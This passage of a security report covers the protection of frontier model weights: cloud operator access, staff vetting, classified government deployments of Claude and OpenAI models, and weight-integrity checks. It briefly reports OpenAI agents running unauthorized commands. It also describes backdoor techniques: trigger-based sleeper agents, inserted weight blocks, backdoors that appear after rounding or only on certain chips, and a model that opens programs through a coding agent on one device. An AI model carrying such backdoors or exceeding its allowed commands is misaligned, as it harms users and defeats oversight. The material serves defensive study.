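Amazon hired the British security company NCC Group to review the Nitro design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, found that the design fully supported seven claims, including that employees cannot log in to hosts and that the system logs every use of the administrative commands. They interviewed Amazon's engineers and read internal documents, but did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that the servers matched the design. They also left out physical security, the hypervisor, the Nitro cards' own software and most of the control plane. Their review is good evidence that Amazon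 designed Nitro without a hidden login, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could not compromise it.

Amazon has since added mathematical proofs for one part of this design. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, with proofs that it keeps the machines isolated. The proofs are 330,000 lines long, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). They cover starting, running and shutting down virtual machines, and they assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The component is available only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, so it doesn't protect models on Intel or AMD servers. According to Wilson, Amazon's service terms also include the limits on operator access, which gives customers a contractual claim if Amazon breaks them.

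#### What the control plane can still do

The control plane can start and stop virtual machines, collect operational measurements and install signed updates to the hypervisor and the Nitro cards while customers' programs keep running. Someone who controlled it could therefore shut down replicas. Redford and Kuan report that quotas limit how many machines one authorized person can affect in a given period, and they compare the likely damage to that from a small hardware failure.

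The updates are a greater concern for weights, because a malicious one could add the access the original design left out. Redford and Kuan concluded that Amazon's development and approval procedures would stop any single operator or developer from introducing such an update. They could not test those procedures, so a model owner still has to trust Amazon as a company, though not each of its technicians.

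Nitro also doesn't restrict the customer's own staff. If a laboratory rents Nitro machines, its engineers, or anyone who steals one of their logins, can log in to the laboratory's virtual machines and dump the memory. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to build its own no-login system on top of Nitro.

Amazon designed Mantle, the engine that runs models on Bedrock, to give its operators no access. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the engine has no remote-login tools or serial consoles, accepts only signed software updates, and uses attestation for the components that handle weights. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that all Bedrock models run on Mantle.

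If Mantle works as described, Amazon's technicians cannot log in to the machines running Claude on Bedrock. But Amazon has not disclosed who can change the key policy or read the store that supplies the weights, so it is still unclear who could read Claude's weights. NCC Group's review came more than two years before Amazon announced Mantle.

### Approval and emergency access during an outage

Many companies still let engineers log in, but only for a limited time. An engineer requests access to a particular machine and gives a reason, a colleague approves the request, and the system issues a credential that expires after perhaps an hour. An engineer who needs two hours a week has access about 1% of the time, so someone who steals their login at a random moment would usually still have to request access and persuade someone to approve it.

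During an outage, the approver may not answer. If each person on call responds within 15 minutes 95% of the time, a repair that needs two people can start promptly in only about 90% of cases. Adding a third person on call, so that any two of the three can act, raises this to 99.3%. Filling that third position requires giving access to five more people at a site with its own round-the-clock staff, or one more at each of three hubs.

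The approval system can also fail during an outage. If it uses the company's ordinary login service and that service is down, nobody can get permission to repair the service. A credential may also expire halfway through a repair, leaving the engineer unable to renew it. Amazon's administrative commands rely on short-lived credentials too. Redford and Kuan judged that these last long enough to survive an interruption in the service that issues them, but not long enough to allow much misuse.

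Companies therefore often keep emergency access, which bypasses normal approval and which they log and review afterwards. It might consist of an administrator account whose security key sits in a safe. This has its own ways of failing:

- The credential may no longer work, because nobody has tested it since the last change to the login system.
- The outage may have stopped the logging service, so that there is nothing to review.
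- An attacker may cause the outage to make staff open the safe, then steal the session of whoever logs in.
- Staff may start using the account for routine work because it is quicker.

A review the next morning also comes too late to stop a theft. In the earlier example, a compressed copy of the weights could leave one region in 27 minutes. And because an emergency account often works everywhere, it adds to the shared risk q.

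Amazon's Nitro has no emergency procedure that can bypass its protections, according to Redford and Kuan. A model owner could copy most of this design by giving the emergency account only the powers needed to restore service. Staff using it could restart machines, redirect requests and return to an earlier approved version, but could not decrypt the weights, attach a debugger or edit the key policy.

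That would not help if the key policy itself were the problem, for example if a mistaken edit stopped every new machine from getting the key. Someone would have to change the policy, and an attacker would want to make the same kind of change. The owner could still require two people to make the change and accept a longer wait, since the replicas already running would continue to answer requests. For most public services, an hour of reduced capacity would do much less harm than losing the model, though a hospital or an army might weigh the delay differently.

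### Staff rules in the SL5 draft

The SL5 standard drafted by Thiergart and colleagues requires more staff vetting than any of these arrangements. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

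The obligations grow with access. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel. Custodians face restrictions even after they leave, and the company closely monitors their use of the most sensitive systems.

Sensitive operations on the weights or their keys require two people, at least one of them a custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. The draft repeats a warning from the US standards agency NIST that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response.

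Only custodians may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A custodian must stay with everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and equipment suppliers. If both people present had to be custodians, each building would need ten by the earlier arithmetic, plus any needed as escorts. Ten buildings would need at least a hundred, so the rule suits a few large sites much better than a widely spread fleet. The escort rule sets a level of clearance but not of technical skill, and Microsoft's escorts had clearances too. A custodian watching a supplier replace a network switch would help only if the custodian could recognise a suspicious switch.

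AI agents now hold operational privileges too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents ran unauthorized commands on the company's research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but leave measures specific to them for later versions.

Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out agents of the most capable states. A company can use only sources that are legal for private employers, and a foreign intelligence service could spend years preparing a recruit to pass the company's checks. Staff on classified systems have government clearance. For other AI systems, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that laboratories might need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers, and they list the question as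 unresolved.

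## Frontier models in classified and air-gapped government clouds

People who work on the US government's classified clouds need security clearances, and the clouds have no open route to the internet, which rules out most remote attacks. But the isolation also limits the model's developer, who may be unable to see how the government uses the model, fix a fault or find out who has copied the weights.

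### Classified regions and impact levels

A classified region is a group of data centres that a cloud company builds for government work at one level of secrecy. Amazon opened a Top Secret region for the intelligence agencies in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. Microsoft, Google and Oracle now offer classified clouds too. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rates clouds by impact level (IL), according to the most sensitive information they may hold:

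| Rating | Most sensitive information allowed | Usual network |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or low-sensitivity information | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled but unclassified information | The military's unclassified network |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | The same network, with stricter separation from other customers |
| IL6 | Secret | The military's Secret network |
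| No impact level | Top Secret | Separate Top Secret networks |

The impact level (IL) scale stops at Secret, and intelligence agencies approve Top Secret systems under their own rules. Claude received approval for IL4 and IL5 in June 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these as the highest levels for unclassified information. An IL5 approval therefore doesn't show that a model runs on classified systems. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, is also for sensitive but unclassified work.

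A classified network is not necessarily air-gapped. The Secret network connects bases and offices around the world and has a great many users. Agencies also link networks of different classification levels through guards, devices that inspect each file and pass only approved types. A strictly air-gapped system has no such link, so data can enter only on physical media.

People often use "air-gapped" both for systems with no outside network connection and for cloud regions on a classified network. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court that Claude ran on an "air-gapped" system managed by a third-party contractor, according to AIChief. If he meant a region on a classified network, many people could send Claude requests, and an intruder elsewhere on that network could try to reach the servers running it.

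### Getting weights in

Agencies don't publish how they import a frontier model. These steps follow the usual practice for bringing software into a classified system:

1. The developer encrypts the checkpoint and signs a list of hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes.
2. Staff on the unclassified side check the hashes and scan the files for malicious code.
3. The files cross through a data diode, a link whose hardware can send data in only one direction, or a cleared courier carries them in on a new drive.
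4. Cleared staff check the hashes again, copy the files to the region's own storage and install the serving software.
5. The agency tests the model and approves it for use.

A diode running at one gigabit per second would carry the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples in about four and a half hours. Sending only the changed weights would save little time, because the scans, tests and approvals probably take much longer than the transfer. A diode also helps prevent theft, since nothing can leave through it. A drive can carry data out as well as in, so agencies generally keep any drive that has been connected to a classified system and eventually destroy it.

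Scanning works better on code than on weights. Some older checkpoint formats can run code when opened, and a scanner can check for that. But scanning two terabytes of numbers can't show how a model will behave, so the government has to test it. According to the California district court, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A deployed model doesn't change, so each new version has to completely replace the old one and go through the tests again.

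The judge noted that the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden vulnerability. That settled the legal point, but whether the tests could miss one remains an open technical question. Anthropic's 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents" showed that a model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its prompt, and a tester who does not know the trigger could easily miss the hidden behavior.

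Public dates give only a rough idea of how far classified versions lag behind public releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft had it running in a Top Secret cloud about 14 months later, in May 2024. Microsoft had to prepare the whole system for that first model, so later ones should take less time. OpenAI agreed to serve the Pentagon's classified systems in late February 2026, and its models were in use there by early September. That interval of about six months shows how long the contract took to carry out, not how old the models were.

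Government users can also lag in what they can do with a model. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and says it lets them do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's lack of a programming interface and AI agents. GenAI.mil is unclassified, and classified systems may well have other limits.

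### The deployments so far

Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had spent 18 months preparing GPT-4 for an isolated Top Secret cloud. The model could read users' files but did not learn from them, which kept one user's secrets from reaching another through the weights. Microsoft, not OpenAI, deployed this copy. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company at first held back from its own classified contract because its safeguards were not ready.

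In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company, to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open's *The Claude War*. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, in March 2025. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks. Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 seems to contradict this, but the claim may be true of developers deploying their own models. In its lawsuit, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic also says Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Michael, the Pentagon official quoted below, likewise said the department had relied on a single model.

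In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) covers more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that Biddle obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One document concerns OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. In September, he was still waiting for the equivalent documents for the other three companies.

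OpenAI announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon on February 28, 2026, a day after the government broke with Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI's agreement allows all lawful purposes, with stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An update on March 2 excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a separate agreement.

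The department's chief information officer ordered staff on March 5 to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days (by September 1). By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. He said Maven, the intelligence-analysis system that Palantir runs for the military, had switched "months ago", and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok.

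*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre, said in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, said the removal ran late because Claude was built into so many systems. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but he had an interest in saying so because Palantir carried out much of the switch.

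In August the California court ruled the ban illegal, but in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to use Claude again, because the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

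Google's classified deployment is harder to trace than those of the other replacements. In 2025, Google announced that the air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud had approval for Secret and Top Secret work and could run Gemini. Google was also among the companies whose models the Pentagon tested in June. But Michael named only ChatGPT and Grok when he described which models Maven's users had, so it is unclear how much Gemini is used for classified work.

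### Who controls the copy

OpenAI and Anthropic describe very different arrangements. Anthropic's account comes from sworn declarations that the government did not dispute, while OpenAI's comes from its own announcement.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's role after delivery | Answers feedback and requests | Runs a "safety stack" of protective software around the model |
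| Monitoring | Software scores the risk of prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers |
| Power to block a request | None, apart from refusals trained into the model | Implied, since OpenAI controls the safety stack |
| Developer's staff on site | None described | Cleared engineers, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| How the developer enforces its limits | By contract only | By contract and through the safety stack |

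In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked Anthropic whether it could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered that it had no visibility, no technical control and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. The government had based its case largely on the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it produced no evidence that this was possible.

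The two accounts can both be true because they describe different systems. Anthropic handed a model to the department or its contractor, while OpenAI agreed to stay involved in running one. OpenAI draws the same contrast when it says other laboratories relied mainly on usage policies. "Cloud-only" rules out edge devices, such as computers inside drones. This also protects the weights, since an enemy can capture a drone much more easily than a data centre. But it doesn't determine who has control, because Claude also ran in a cloud.

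OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. On an isolated network, a new classifier has to pass the same inspection as a new model. OpenAI's cleared staff would also have to read the results inside the network and could not show classified prompts to colleagues without clearance. A few employees might therefore be able to verify the limits, but the company as a whole would have to rely on their reports. OpenAI doesn't say how much these employees can see or whether the Pentagon can refuse an update.

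OpenAI's account is also somewhat at odds with the government's case against Anthropic. A company that can update classifiers can probably block requests, which is close to the power the Pentagon said it could not allow Anthropic to have. Either the department accepted this from OpenAI, perhaps on the condition that it approves updates, or OpenAI has less control than its announcement suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the second view in an internal memo published by the news site The Information. He called the safety layer "safety theater", though he was describing a rival on the day it replaced his company.

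Training is the only safeguard that stays with the weights wherever they go. The appeals court relied on this when it upheld the Pentagon's ban on Claude. Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*, quotes the court's finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" that had stopped some government tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic having no access after delivery, because a developer trains a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it.

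Governments have a reason to want fewer refusals, since the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft clause that it rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Theft of such a model would be especially dangerous because the thief would not have to train the refusals out.

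### Deleting the weights of a removed vendor

Michael's 90% figure measures how much work had moved to other models, not how many copies of Claude's weights had been erased. Anthropic could not erase them itself because it had no access. Amodei had offered to help remove Claude from the department's systems, but the people who control the machines would have to delete the weights.

Under ordinary cloud practice, copies could remain in several places:

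| Possible leftover copy | Who could erase it | What could support a claim of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Regional store and backups | The contractor or cloud company | A record that the key no longer exists |
| Caches on serving machines | The same companies | The same record, if the caches were encrypted |
| Copies made for testing | The cloud company or the department | An inventory of every test system |
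| Drives used for delivery | The agency's security staff | A signed destruction record |

Destroying the encryption key is the quickest way to delete weights, for example when an owner retires an old version, but it doesn't affect unencrypted copies or a key that someone saved earlier. A log can show that a particular copy was deleted, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance before the dispute, so it could employ cleared people to witness a deletion, but the department would still have to let them in.

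The department also had reasons to keep a copy. Michael told the court that the department was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious changes, which is difficult without the files. It might also want a fallback if the replacements performed badly. Neither reason shows that it kept the weights, but a developer should not assume that its weights will be deleted when a contract ends.

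Permission that expires unless renewed, as under the Weight Custody Manifest, would give a developer more protection. But if the developer controlled the renewals, it would have the off switch that the Pentagon feared. If the government controlled them, a contractor couldn't secretly run a removed model, but the developer wouldn't be protected from the government. A renewal period of several months might be acceptable to both because it couldn't interrupt a short operation, though it would also leave a removed model usable for months.

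### Whether isolation is worth the cost

The usual argument for isolation is that it protects the user's secrets. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. It argues that a cloud-based AI provider can see everything its customers ask, and cites Samsung employees who leaked the company's source code through ChatGPT. An air gap solves that problem well, but it does less about two other dangers the report raises, hidden biases and prompt injection (instructions concealed in text that the model reads). The biases come in with the weights, and a hostile document can carry such instructions onto an isolated network.

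Isolation also protects weights, because a thief on the internet cannot reach the servers and the two terabytes of weights cannot leave through a link that only lets data in. The remaining risk is mostly from insiders. In 2010, the army analyst Chelsea Manning, who had a clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from the Secret network onto discs. The weights are much larger than those documents but still fit on a small drive, so controls on drives and ports matter at least as much as clearances. Cleared staff may also lack the skill to judge what they are installing, as Microsoft's escorts did.

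If a model is also sold publicly, isolating the government's copy does little to reduce the fleet's overall risk of theft. In the earlier probability model, a fleet with ten trust domains and a 5% shared risk had a 14.1% chance of losing the weights in a year. If the owner adds a Secret and a Top Secret region, each with its own control plane, the total rises to 14.3% if each new region has a 0.1% risk, or 15.8% if each has a 1% risk. Good isolation keeps the increase small, but a thief can still target the other ten domains.

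The security of the government cloud matters more for a model that only the government uses, such as Claude Gov. But the developer may still keep the checkpoint where it trained the model. If so, the weights are no safer than the developer's storage, however well the government guards its copies.

In return, the developer gives up much of its ability to detect and fix security problems. If it finds a serious flaw in its serving software, it can fix its own fleet within hours, but an isolated region has to import and approve the fix first. This delay is less dangerous than it would be on the internet because fewer attackers can reach the flaw. The loss of monitoring is harder to offset. Anthropic could not watch for unusual copying of Claude Gov's weights. If a contractor's administrator had stolen them, Anthropic would have found out only if someone inside had noticed and been allowed to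 report the theft to the company.

The exchange is usually good for the government, because its own secrets are at stake and it keeps control of the system. The developer has to trust the government and its contractors to guard the weights, report any theft and delete the files afterwards. Having its own security-cleared staff, like those OpenAI describes, would make the developer less dependent on them, but each additional person with access to the weights adds to the insider risk.

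## Checking that every machine loaded the right weights

A developer without access to a partner's or a government's machines cannot directly check whether they run the model it delivered. Even in its own fleet, an owner with 2,000 hosts needs an automatic way to check that none has loaded a damaged, outdated or sabotaged copy. The usual method is to compare short fingerprints of the weights, first in the stored file and then, much less often, in the running machine's memory.

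### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length number called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a two-terabyte checkpoint. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file.

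An attacker who can replace both the file and its published hash would still get past this check, so the owner signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact hash.

A single hash of the whole checkpoint shows that something changed but not where. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can locate the change. The owner splits the file into pieces, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For four pieces:

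h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)  h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Suppose someone alters piece 3 on one host's disk. The host builds its own tree as it reads the file and finds that its root differs from the signed one. It then fetches the genuine h₁₂ and h₃₄, which it can trust because together they produce the signed root. Its own h₁₂ matches, so pieces 1 and 2 are intact. Its h₃₄ does not match, so it compares the hashes one level down and finds that only h₃ is wrong, which means it only needs a new copy of piece 3.

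The two-terabyte model from the earlier examples would split into two million pieces of one megabyte each, in a tree 21 levels deep. The host would find the altered piece after 21 such steps, without rereading the rest, and download one megabyte instead of two terabytes. All the hashes in the tree take up about 128 megabytes. A host can also check a piece from a neighbouring machine against the signed root, using 21 other hashes (672 bytes), so it doesn't have to trust the neighbour.

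According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes. At three minutes per 100 gigabytes, the two-terabyte model would take an hour, which would cancel out the time saved by the fast loaders. But the pieces of a hash tree are independent, so a GPU can hash thousands of them at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) did this with the weights already in GPU memory. Its fastest method was 11 to 269 times faster than a conventional processor, depending on the model and the hash function. The largest gain came with SHA-3. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the same GPU was at most about 30 times faster.

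### What a model signature covers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer first makes a manifest listing every file in the model with its hash. The list can include configuration files and tokenizers (which split text into tokens) as well as weights, because changing any of these can change what the model does. One signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files. NVIDIA signs model versions in this format.

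The standard lets each organisation decide who holds the key. A company can use its existing certificate system, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. It can also use a service called Sigstore to sign without keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore ties the signature to a login and records it in a log. The log can be private, which would suit a laboratory that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model.

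Whoever checks a signature has to know whose to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name. IBM's instructions for its Granite models therefore have users check for one particular IBM address. In a fleet, the loader should accept only the release system's signature. If it accepted any employee's signature, an attacker could approve a sabotaged checkpoint with one stolen login.

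A correct signature doesn't show what the weights do. A talk at a 2026 conference of OWASP, a software security foundation, described a backdoor made of 136 kilobytes of new weights, inserted between two blocks of a security model published by Cisco. If someone adds a backdoor like this before the owner signs the weights, the altered weights will pass the signature check. Insiders are well placed to do this. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

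The signature on an old checkpoint stays valid, so an attacker could give a machine last year's checkpoint, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, and it would pass every check. To prevent this, the owner has to tell machines which version is current as well as which ones are genuine.

### One model, many sets of bytes

A fleet seldom runs the exact file that came out of training, because the owner first rounds, splits and rearranges the weights for its serving machines. Each conversion produces different bytes, so the original signature no longer matches. If a company serves one model on three families of chip, with two numeric formats and two ways of splitting it on each, it has

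3 × 2 × 2 = 12

sets of files to sign. It has 24 while it keeps the previous release for rollback, and more if it gives each site its own watermark.

Spoczynski and Melara note that every such conversion needs a new measurement and a new signature. The signed record should contain the root hashes of the input and output, and the exact program and settings used. An investigator could then trace the weights on any machine back to the checkpoint the owner approved. Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, similarly proposes signing both the full-precision weights and the rounded ones.

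These records are tiny, and the hard part is protecting the machine that makes them. An intruder on that machine could alter the weights during conversion and get a genuine signature on the result. To detect this, the owner can run the conversion twice, on separately managed machines, and compare the roots. This works only if the conversion produces identical bytes each time, as with the reproducible builds described earlier.

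Comparing roots would not catch a checkpoint designed to turn malicious when converted. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle et al., 2026) cites earlier attacks of this kind, including backdoors that stay dormant at full precision and emerge after rounding. An owner who runs safety tests only on the original would miss these attacks, so each of the twelve versions needs its own tests.

### Reporting which weights a machine loaded

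Attestation as described so far identifies the loader but not the weights, because the same loader can run many models. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a system must also measure the model file to attest to a model version, and that not all deployments do.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a TEE that hashes the weights once at startup and signs the digest together with a fresh number from the verifier. The verifier compares the digest with the expected one. Later attestations refer back to the startup digest. Alternatively, the owner could write the expected root hash into the loader's measured settings and have the loader reject any weights that don't match. The ordinary measurement then covers the weights too, but a release in twelve versions adds twelve entries to the list of approved measurements.

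It also matters where the machine computes the hash. If the main processor hashes the weights and then sends them to the accelerator, an attacker can change them in between. Hashing them in accelerator memory, as Sentry does, removes that gap. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the checking is secure. Spoczynski and Melara, who work for Intel, want to run the check inside a TEE that extends to the GPU. In October 2025, that part of their design was still pending Intel's TDX Connect feature.

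### Changes after loading

A machine can load the right weights and later run wrong ones, because a fault or stray radiation sometimes flips a bit in memory. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data, enough to repair one flipped bit and usually to detect two.

An attacker can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, which may belong to somebody else. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to the memory of a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They could flip only eight bits in the four memory banks they attacked, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model.

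The researchers shared the card with a victim running image-recognition models and arranged for a weight to be stored on one of the weak bits. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In the worst case, such a flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. Flips in the less significant bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

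The attack needs conditions that a frontier fleet can mostly avoid. In the experiment, error correction was off and the attacker ran programs on the same card as the victim. The researchers found no flips on an A100, which has the stacked memory that large AI chips use, though its built-in error correction may have hidden some. They also note that confidential computing blocks this route by giving each GPU to a single customer. A model that suddenly gets everything wrong is easy to notice, so the attack is better suited to causing an outage than to planting a hidden behaviour.

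Turning on error correction slowed AI workloads on the A6000 by 3–10%, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. It no longer looks sufficient for cards of this type. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, hammered the rows next to the target harder than the decoy rows that distract the card's defences:

| | GPUHammer, 2025 | GPUThor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with flips | A6000 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 |
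| Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | 16 | About 72,000 to 377,000 |
| With error correction on | Not tested | About one crash an hour on the A6000, and some silent corruption |

With so many bit flips, some blocks get three at once, and the error correction can then change the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. All four cards are workstation models, so the result matters more for small deployments on shared hardware than for racks of H100s or B200s.

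Malicious code inside the serving program can change the weights much more precisely. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated this for Stealthium, a company that sells tools for detecting such tampering. They imported a malicious Python library that rewrote part of a small test model in GPU memory, using a published technique for editing individual facts. The model then answered the same question differently, while the checkpoint on disk stayed unchanged. They controlled the whole setup, so the demonstration shows that the edit is possible, not that anyone has done it to a commercial service. But a malicious library is a realistic way to get the code in. They list two widely used AI libraries that attackers compromised in spring 2026 to steal credentials.

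### Hashing the weights again

An owner could look for such changes by rehashing the weights in accelerator memory while the service runs.

| Change | Would rehashing catch it? |
|---|---|
| A flipped bit that stays in the weights | Yes, at the next check |
| An edit by a malicious library | Yes, unless the library can interfere with the check |
| An edit undone before the next check | No |
| Added code that alters the model's intermediate results | No, because the weights are unchanged |
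| A backdoor in the signed checkpoint | No |

Hashing the weights on the GPU appears to use little of a fleet's capacity. Gan and Ghodsi's 8.6-gigabyte test model took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. If their largest speed-up applies to that time, the GPU hashed about 90 gigabytes per second, and a chip holding 250 gigabytes of weights would need around three seconds. A fleet of 2,000 replicas that stopped each one for three seconds an hour would lose the output of fewer than two. Checking every minute would use 5% of capacity. The method also needs little spare memory, about 1.6 gigabytes per chip at the test's ratio of spare memory to weights. A simpler version first copies the weights into one continuous block, which doubles the memory needed and would not fit on a full chip.

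A bigger difficulty is finding something trustworthy to run the check. If the check runs inside the serving program, a malicious library there can report the expected hash. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for models on users' own devices, puts a timer in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE requests proof about a few layers, chosen at random so that an attacker can't predict them, and stops the model if the answer is wrong or late.

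Suppose a model has 80 layers, an attacker has altered one, and each check covers four. A single check has a 5% chance of including the altered layer. Reaching 95% takes 59 checks, or about an hour at one check per minute. Sampling at this rate requires three times as much hashing as one full check per hour, so its advantage is that the pauses are short and unpredictable.

### The same weights on different chips

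A machine that passes every weight check may still behave differently from the one the owner tested. Chips round the result after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add the numbers, and that order can differ between chips. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the exact answer is 1, but an A100 returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905. Such differences are normally harmless, but the researchers altered image-recognition models so that a chosen picture got different labels on two NVIDIA chips. This worked in more than 94% of attempts for almost every pair of chips.

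Loose and colleagues extended the idea to language models. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to amplify the tiny differences between chips into a signal, then to write insecure code when the signal indicated an A100. On difficult programming tasks, it wrote vulnerable code 49% of the time on an A100 and 15.7% on an H200, compared with 11.8% before they added the malicious behaviour, so an inspector using an H200 would have seen little wrong. In a simpler test with a smaller model, the method also distinguished NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips, a mixture that a multi-cloud fleet might use.

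Calculating in 32-bit precision destroyed the signal in that simpler test, as did removing the smallest 10% of the weights. But 32-bit arithmetic is slow, and Möller and colleagues' attack on image models worked at that precision. Loose and colleagues also did not test an attacker who had prepared for these defences.

In November 2026, the security company CertiK got a modified model to act directly rather than write insecure code. *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes running the model, a copy of the open 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on an Apple M5 Max computer and on an NVIDIA A100. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hashes, and the model contained no check for the device's name. CertiK connected each in turn to the coding agent Codex, which had permission to run commands, and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The calculator opened when the model was running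 on the Mac, but Codex only replied politely when it was running on the A100.

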